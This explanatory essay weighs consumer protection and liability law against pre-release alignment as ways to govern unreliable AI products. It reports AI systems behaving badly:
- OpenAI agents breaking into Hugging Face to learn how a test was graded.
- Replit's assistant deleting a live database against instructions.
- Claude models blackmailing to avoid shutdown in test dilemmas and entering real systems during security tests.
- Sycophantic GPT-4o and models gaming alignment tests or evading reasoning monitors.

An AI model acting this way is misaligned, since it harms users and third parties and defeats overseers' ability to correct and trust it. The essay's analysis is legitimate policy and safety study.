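# Consumer protection and liability law as ways to govern unreliable AI products

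## How AI products fail and which laws already apply

An unreliable AI product is an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the market that fails at what its maker sells it to do, or at something people foreseeably use it for. It may give wrong answers, miss what it should detect, or act against its users' interests. Most of the law that can apply to these failures is older than AI: statutes against deceptive and unfair selling, product liability law, and the general duty to take reasonable care. Lawyers, AI researchers and legislators disagree about how much this law can do to address these failures, and how much depends on making AI models behave as intended before anyone sells them.

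One of the best-documented failures happened in Michigan. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a computer system called MIDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide automatically whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. By August 2015 it had made about 50,000 fraud findings. Most were wrong, though the published figures differ. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 as false, with the review still going on, and that 93% of the findings no human had checked were wrong. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Many lost wages, tax refunds or their homes, and when lawyers challenged the findings,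 neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes one man, Brian Russell, who filed for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

The same researchers describe how Davone Jackson lost his low-income housing after RealPage, an automated tool that landlords use to screen tenants, attached a false arrest record to his name. He spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

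The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a chatbot that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, and a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. It adds that AI systems have generally become more reliable since early 2025, but that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for fields such as medicine.

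These cases are all failures of functionality, which means whether a system works for its stated purpose, not whether that purpose is good. Functionality is hard to define. Raji and colleagues consider "fitness for a product's intended use" but object that some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's own claims is not quite enough either, since a vendor can claim too little. Instead of settling on a definition, Raji and colleagues catalogue types of failure.

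The Michigan claimants got money, but not through consumer law. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that their class action accused the state of taking their property without due process. In January 2024 a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 of them. Four others brought claims against the contractors that had designed and sold the software, and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. None of these people had bought anything from the contractors, and Jackson had bought nothing from RealPage, whose customer was the landlord. Several of the laws discussed below depend on a sale, but the person an AI product harms is often not the buyer.

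### Deceptive and unfair selling

In an invented case, a company sells a $10-a-month app that asks about symptoms and tells users whether to see a doctor. The company promises in its advertising that the app will catch emergencies "as reliably as a nurse". It licenses the underlying AI model from a larger firm, so the larger firm is the developer and the company is the deployer. A 52-year-old woman reports nausea and an aching jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack. The app suggests that she has indigestion and should rest. She waits until morning and suffers lasting heart damage.

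Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under a policy statement that the agency still uses (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled or that the seller meant to mislead.

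Several parts of that statement bear directly on AI products. The agency presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material. A fine-print disclaimer may not cure a misleading headline. If a seller targets a particular group, such as the seriously ill, the agency judges the claim by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A sale also implies that the product is fit for the purpose the company sells it for, so a seller can deceive buyers without making any express claim. The agency generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously.

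The app's promise about nurses is express, and it concerns health. If the evidence does not support it, the advertising is deceptive, even if the woman never downloaded the app. A "not medical advice" line in the terms of service may not change that. If the company had instead prominently advertised that the app misses one heart attack in ten, the deception case would be far weaker, though the app would be just as dangerous to her.

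A practice can be unfair whatever the seller said. Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), lets the agency call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. Heart damage is plainly a substantial injury. It is arguable whether the woman could reasonably have avoided it, since she had no way to check the app's answer but could have rung a doctor. The last condition requires weighing the harm against the app's benefits, which may include sending other users to hospital in time who would otherwise have stayed at home.

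Private people cannot sue under Section 5. An FTC (2025) memo on the agency's powers lists no remedies that states or private parties can seek under the Act. The agency can order a company to stop or ask a federal court for an injunction, but getting money is harder. Civil penalties mostly require that a company has broken an existing order or a formal FTC rule. To win refunds where no rule applies, the agency must first finish an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A first-time offender that sincerely believed in its app might therefore have to change its advertising but pay nothing.

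State law fills part of that gap. Every state and the District of Columbia has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can enforce, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. Consumers can usually sue as well, under a private right of action. The strength of these laws varies widely. *Consumer Protection in the States*, a survey for the National Consumer Law Center (Carter, 2018), found maximum civil penalties ranging from $1,000 to $50,000. Nine states barred consumers from enforcing certain key prohibitions or from suing certain kinds of business, and 21 didn't allow suits over intangible injuries such as invasion of privacy. Court decisions in Rhode Island and in Michigan, where MIDAS was used, had left the statutes covering almost no consumer transactions. Legislatures have since amended some of these laws.

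Remedies also differ by state. Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws* explains that under one California statute, a person who has lost money can seek an injunction but not damages. The woman with the app could probably sue over her subscription fee in most states, but whether she could also recover damages for the harm to her heart depends on where she lives.

Massachusetts's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth’s Consumer Protection*, issued in April 2024, applies the state's existing consumer protection statute to developers, suppliers and users of AI. According to the law firm Troutman's *Massachusetts Issues Advisory Opinion With Implications for Private Equity Firms*, false claims about an AI system's quality or usability may count as unfair or deceptive, and the system must be usable for the purpose its seller advertises.

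### Defective products and careless companies

Product liability starts from an injury. It makes the manufacturers and sellers of a defective product pay damages to the people it hurts, typically for physical injury or damage to property. The injured person need not be the buyer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces that rule to an early twentieth-century case about a Buick, after which a pedestrian could sue the maker of a defective car with which he had no contract. The law recognises three kinds of defect:

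- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own plan, like a hairline crack that makes one glass bottle explode. The app would have one if a corrupted update had reached the woman's phone and nobody else's. With software this is uncommon, because users mostly run the same copy.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, present in every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. If the app gives too little weight to the symptoms she reported, every user with those symptoms faces the same danger.
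- A failure to warn means leaving out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the company's tests had shown that the app often missed heart attacks in women, and it kept quiet, she has a claim of this kind. The duty to warn can continue after the sale, as users' complaints come in.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. It applies in full to manufacturing defects, so a bottler is liable for an exploding bottle even if its factory was well run. Sharkey writes that most courts now judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and judge warnings by what was reasonable, so "strict" product liability in those two areas has come to resemble negligence. She also argues that the developer supplying an app's AI model may be liable as the maker of a defective component. These rules apply only if an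 app is legally a product, which courts and scholars dispute.

Negligence avoids the dispute because it applies to conduct of every kind, including services. To win damages, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused her harm. The woman's case would depend on how the company behaved, such as whether it tested the app on patients like her or what it did when earlier users complained. If her clinic had recommended the app without checking it, she could sue the clinic too. A careful company might win even though its app was wrong, whereas under true strict liability its care would be no defence.

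### Warranty and public nuisance

A sale can also carry implied warranties, which are promises the law adds even if neither party wrote them down. Nearly every state has adopted the rules on the sale of goods in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Under those rules, a merchant who sells goods impliedly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose in mind and is relying on the seller's judgement, the seller also impliedly promises that the goods suit that purpose. A buyer who sues for breach of implied warranty does not have to prove carelessness. She can recover the difference in value between what she received and what she should have received, and in some cases damages for injury as well. However, sellers can often disclaim implied warranties with words such as "as is". The app's terms of service very likely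 do so, and a software subscription may not count as a sale of goods.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or freedom from a danger to public health. States and cities usually bring these suits; a private person can sue only for a harm different in kind from everyone else's. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance and sometimes to pay for cleaning it up. States have tried this theory against sellers of consumer products, with mixed results. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. One woman's missed heart attack is a private injury and would not qualify. An attorney general would have to show that the app endangered public health across the state and persuade a judge that selling a bad product interferes with a public right.

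### Before release and after harm

Product liability, negligence and warranty all impose liability after the fact, which lawyers call *ex post*. *Ex ante* rules are those a company must satisfy before it may sell a product. Prescription drugs are subject to both. The Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on the market, and patients injured by the drug can sue afterwards. Sharkey points out that the two approaches depend on different people and different information. A central authority writes and enforces *ex ante* rules, and it must know enough about the risks in advance to write good ones. Injured people bring lawsuits, which affect safety indirectly, through what a company expects to pay.

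For the symptom checker, an *ex ante* rule might require the company to test the app on several thousand recorded cases, including heart attacks in women, and show a regulator the results before selling it. Under liability alone, no regulator checks the results before the app is sold, and the company has a financial reason to run the tests only if it thinks skipping them will cost more. Consumer protection law falls between the two. The FTC usually acts against practices already under way, but its injunctions govern a company's future conduct. If a practice is widespread, the FTC can also write a general rule against it, with civil penalties for companies that knowingly break the rule.

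Alignment also takes place largely before release, but it is a job for engineers. It means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, so it is separate from how capable the model is. The app might have missed the heart attack because the model lacked an ability, having never learned that an aching jaw can be a symptom. Or the model might have been able to recognise the signs but still told an anxious user that she was fine, because its training had rewarded answers that people liked to hear. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it is a failure of alignment. The woman can show that the advertising was false without knowing which of the two happened, but she may need to find out to prove a design defect.

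## The case for treating AI failures as ordinary product failures

Raji and colleagues think anyone judging an AI product should ask whether it works before asking whether it is fair, explainable or aligned. People can reasonably disagree about whether a working product's benefits justify its harms, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market. Performance is also often easier to measure than fairness, so a vendor has less room to dispute the result.

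"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that researchers and policymakers usually skip the step of checking whether an AI product works. For example, audits of hiring software mostly check that it selects applicants from protected groups at a rate at least four-fifths of that for other applicants. They rarely check whether it can tell good employees from bad ones, so a program that picked applicants at random would usually pass. Critics of AI often assume that the products work, too. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts and turns them into warnings. Cambridge Analytica's product was "barely better than chance" at scoring voters' personalities, yet many people feared that the consultancy could use those scores to steer votes.

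### Four kinds of failure

To find out how AI products fail, Raji and colleagues began with a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its own failure had reportedly caused the harm. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the tags into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Because the collection contains only failures that somebody noticed, it can't be used to estimate what share of AI products fail, but it is better evidence of how many ways they can fail.

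Some products attempt a task that no software could perform. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Other tasks are impossible because the data needed do not exist. Software that predicts crime needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but police records depend heavily on which crimes victims report and where officers patrol.

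One of the engineering failures involved software used to detect cheating in Britain. In 2014 a BBC investigation found that international students were having other people sit their English exams. The Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for impostors across 58,459 tests. It classed 58% as invalid and another 39% as questionable, which left 3% above suspicion. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling the visas of people with invalid tests. Estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, so if those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues can't be sure that the designers tuned the software to catch cheats at the expense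 of innocent students. They class it as a design failure because the system did so little to protect people it wrongly flagged.

A product can also seem to work in development and then fail in use. When someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, it returned advice on what *not* to do, because its language model handled negation badly.

The failures of communication include Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California compared members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, Rekognition falsely matched 28 of them, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its marketing had used thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the higher figures were in manuals that users did not read. (One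 of the paper's authors, Aaron Horowitz, worked for the national ACLU.)

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, reprinted this taxonomy. It suggested that products built on general-purpose AI may be like any other product in that people come to harm when they misunderstand what it can do.

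AI models have improved enormously since 2021, which weakens some parts of the case more than others. A current model is unlikely to misread the question about seizures. But no improvement will let a model detect criminality from a face, and a company can overstate a good model's abilities as easily as a bad one's.

### Matching laws to failures

Different failures suggest different legal claims. For the United States, Raji and colleagues match them roughly as follows:

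| Legal tool | Failures that fit it | Limits they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive practices | Many kinds, especially impossible tasks | The FTC has no formal power to fine under Section 5 alone |
| Ban on unfair practices | Failures that cause substantial harm, including foreseeable ones after deployment | More controversial than the power over deception |
| Product liability | Especially engineering failures, where the maker could have foreseen the error and built a version that worked | No product liability verdict over defective software as of 2022 |
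| Implied warranty | Products that do not work | Damages roughly limited to the value of the sale |
| Fraud | Knowing sale of "snake oil" | Hard to prove, and none of their cases clearly qualifies |

Raji and colleagues draw on data security cases to argue that the FTC can use its unfairness authority against AI products that fail after deployment. The FTC has sued companies that left consumers' data exposed to unknown hackers, so a company can be responsible for a foreseeable harm that an outsider partly caused. For product liability, they point to the malfunction doctrine, which lets an injured person prove a defect with circumstantial evidence if a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". She may then not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has warned that nobody can guarantee bug-free software, but Raji and colleagues have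 in mind failures so basic that the company should never have shipped the product.

Other areas of law also become easier to use. Raji and colleagues conclude that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." A court can ask whether a hiring tool predicts anything useful before it asks whether the tool discriminates too much. A government decision that relies on a broken tool is arbitrary, which makes it vulnerable to a due process claim like the one the Michigan claimants brought.

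That seems right about authority, but authority does not guarantee a remedy for the people harmed, who are often not the buyers, as in Michigan. If Amazon misled anyone about Rekognition, it misled police departments, and a wrongful arrest is not the kind of physical injury that product liability typically covers. Deception law could still have stopped Amazon's marketing, which might have prevented some false matches, but it would not have compensated the people harmed.

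Legal scholars disagree about how serious this gap is. Tschider, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, finds "very few legal options" for people whom unsafe AI products harm, partly because companies limit their liability by contract, which distances the company that creates the AI from the harm it causes. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes many claims that liability law can't cope with AI to "technological exceptionalism", the belief that each new technology needs its own legal regime. These views are partly compatible, because existing doctrine may cover a harm in principle while contracts and problems of proof keep the injured person from recovering anything.

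A German ruling supports relying on existing law. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own expression. That reasoning could help someone who relied on bad advice about a seizure, although an American court might rule differently.

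### Does alignment assume that systems work?

Raji and colleagues apply the same criticism to alignment. They argue that people who worry about alignment assume the industry can already make AI carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose a good one. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". They therefore consider it extremely premature to fear an AI so intelligent that humans lose control of it.

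Their expectations about timing have held up poorly. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or buying things. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. The agents were capable enough to do damage, and they were plainly not doing what OpenAI wanted.

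The criticism also misdescribes alignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment risk as the concern that an AI will competently pursue a different goal from the one its creators intended. This concern doesn't assume that creators can make a system carry out their objective, since it describes a case in which they have failed to. It does assume that the system is competent, and in 2022 Raji and colleagues could fairly say that many AI products had little competence.

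Their complaint about attention is better supported. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. Regulators can act on wrong answers and false advertising now, without first settling any dispute about superintelligence.

### When a capable system fails its user

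Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The user could fairly describe this as a product that doesn't work, while an alignment researcher could describe it as a model that acted against its user's intent. Both descriptions fit, and it is an open question whether anyone can distinguish the two kinds of failure.

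Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The first has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and they used 26 customer service tasks from the second. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions and introduced faults such as failed connections to other software.

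One of their twelve measures is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. The most recent models were safer, breaking far fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a customer's account. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general, and developers have released more capable models since.

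Whether an AI product works well enough depends on how it is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone. A company that honestly sells a model as a drafting aid could therefore deceive customers by selling the same model as a replacement for staff. The researchers also warn that a reliable agent can still pursue goals its user never intended, so a high reliability score is not evidence of alignment.

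Hägele and colleagues divide failures in another way. They put the same question to a model, generally at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one that gives a different answer each time has high variance. The researchers treat bias as the mark of misalignment and compare failures from variance to industrial accidents. They found that variance made up a larger share of error the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, in some tests, less consistent on the hardest ones.

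This would fit the ordinary-product view, since courts have long experience with industrial accidents. But the frontier models in these tests date from 2025, and bias is an imperfect measure of misalignment. For example, a symptom checker that never learned about aching jaws would make the same mistake every time, so its error would be pure bias even though its goals were fine. Hundreds of agents attacking one company for the same reason also do not look much like random variation.

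As with the symptom checker, a deception case over a coding assistant would not depend on which kind of failure occurred. Cases are harder when a product does what its maker promised. Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a friendly companion, and it agrees with everything a lonely user writes, including his plan to stop taking his heart medicine. The chatbot is as friendly as advertised, and the user may be delighted with it, so Raji and colleagues' simple verdict on broken products does not apply. A regulator would have to weigh harms against benefits under the unfairness test, and a court would probably do something similar in a design defect case.

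Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the matter, and the agents attacked it during a test. A rule about honest selling does little for the victim of a product that is not yet on sale. Negligence is the more natural claim, because it covers careless testing as well as careless selling.

### Liability for a "normal technology"

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a broader version of this outlook. Narayanan had earlier popularised the term "snake oil" for AI products that do not work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that their focus has moved from AI's present-day effects to its medium-term future.

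*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats unsafe AI as a familiar kind of market failure. Customers find it hard to judge a product's safety, so a company can save money by neglecting it and leave others to bear the cost. Regulation can shift that cost back to the company through inspections, liability or labelling. The essay's example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay attributes these failures partly to poor safety. However, the example covers only four companies, including Tesla, and Cruise's setback came from losing its licence to a regulator, not from a lawsuit.

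They contrast social media with cars. The harm from a car crash is fairly easy to trace to the product. Researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, so neither reputation nor regulation has put much pressure on social media companies. Some AI products will resemble cars and others will resemble social media, and liability should work much better for those like cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to precautionary rules because they think nobody can reliably identify AI's risks before deployment. They acknowledge that causes are often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. Their preferred strategy is resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue against restricting what AI companies may release,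 partly because such restrictions burden companies for harms other people would commit. They also admit that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking, which is a problem for relying on existing law because officials have to enforce much of it.

The 2025 essay takes a position on misalignment close to that of Raji and colleagues. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

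The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. They now write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still maintain that society noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were far from causing serious harm. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and policymakers to clarify that liability, which suggests they find existing law unclear. They would also prioritise control over alignment when spending additional money, so that a misaligned agent can do little damage.

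Others share these doubts about agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue.

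People invoke existing law for different ends. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accuses technology executives of promoting their systems as superintelligent and lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". She may be right about their motives, but executives can have selfish reasons to warn of a real danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), supports holding AI companies liable but objects to people on the "technolibertarian right" who use liability as an argument against regulation.

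Raji and colleagues want companies to assess whether an AI system works, and to report its limits honestly, before deploying it widely. They consider self-regulation far from adequate to ensure this.

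## The case for aligning models before they are released

Courts can make companies pay when their models misbehave, but engineers still have to work out how to prevent the misbehavior. Many AI researchers therefore think that making AI reliable depends mainly on how companies train, test and monitor their models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds a commercial argument. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing that companies can build AI responsibly, which raises standards across the industry.

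### From training to monitoring

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has learned from a vast amount of text. They first train it on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate each answer, and the engineers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

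Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run it through standard sets of questions, chat with it to get a feel for its behaviour, and check it against safety requirements. They then try it on a small number of users and look at their ratings. In early 2025, only some of these checks could stop a launch, and those were mostly about harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for false or deceptive answers more to track progress.

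Once a model is in use, the company can monitor its behaviour, change its standing instructions or withdraw it. Some companies also publish a safety framework, which describes how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. It might commit a company to extra safeguards once a model passes a certain threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary.

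### Why a lawsuit may come too late

Damages work best when money can roughly restore what the victim lost, as a refund does for a useless app. Money can't restore a life, and a company responsible for a disaster that killed thousands of people would go bankrupt before it could pay for the harm. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, a court might correctly identify the responsible company, but years too late to do any good.

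As supporters of liability can point out, companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit before anyone gets hurt, but the threat is useful only if their engineers know what to do about the danger. A judge can order a carmaker to fit a safer fuel tank because engineers know how to make one. Many American courts also expect a person who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI that never deceives its users, the injured person has no such design to point to. A court could still order the company to withdraw the product, but it could not make the company build a better one.

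Policymakers face a related problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Damages are a late response because courts award them after harm has occurred.

These arguments are much more persuasive for catastrophes than for everyday failures. Michigan's agency could have avoided accusing innocent people of fraud by having staff check the findings, without any breakthrough in alignment.

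### The flattering version of GPT-4o

One well-documented training failure was arguably also a product defect. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night its staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

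OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to make the model more sycophantic, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, this signal probably pushed the model further towards agreeing. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

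OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks before release measured it. The update did well on the standard tests, and users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. With only those impressions as a reason to hold the update back, OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on whether people liked the answers, the same signal that had helped to cause the problem.

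A lawyer could call the flaw in this update a design defect, since every copy had it. OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts, which might support a claim of negligence. It also admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes, which might support a claim of failure to warn. A safer design already existed, and OpenAI went back to it within days. A judge would therefore have known what to order, unlike in the harder cases that worry alignment researchers.

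No court would have acted as fast as OpenAI did, but OpenAI acted only after the update had reached the public. A person whom the model talked into a rash decision that weekend would still need a legal claim to get any compensation. (Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths that they link to GPT-4o.)

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Such a promise is easy to make, but if the company broke it, the ban on deceptive practices might apply.

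### How well alignment works now

Companies have become better at correcting misbehaviour that they already know about. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic corrected one kind. The researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas and checked whether they would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers mainly attribute this to its safety training, most of which consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself.

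They tried several remedies:

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | About 1% |

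The last remedy used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the one above it, and the text looked nothing like the test. The model trained on this text also performed best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. When the researchers instead trained models on cases resembling the test, the models scored better on the test but no better on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this narrower way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

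If a court or regulator accepted a good score on a known test as proof of reasonable care, companies would have a reason to train their models for that test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this may already be happening. She writes that companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

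Progress may soon be quick and cheap on failures that have good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had not been optimising for. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A company that sells a sycophantic model in 2027 will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have done better. But the agents needed a way to measure each problem, and in April 2025 OpenAI's launch process had no measure of sycophancy.

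Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He doesn't quantify this, and it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' success with advice, since some methods can carry over well even if most don't. For buyers, though, it suggests that good behaviour in a chat window is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it runs a company's accounts. The deployer would have to test it for that job, and could be liable under its own duty of care if it didn't.

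Monitoring is getting harder too. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests before release could also miss dangerous abilities, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

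Monitoring can detect failures long after they happen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which took place in January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few companies could search on that scale, and these searches took place after the models had broken in.

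In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in its previous report to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument behind that rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

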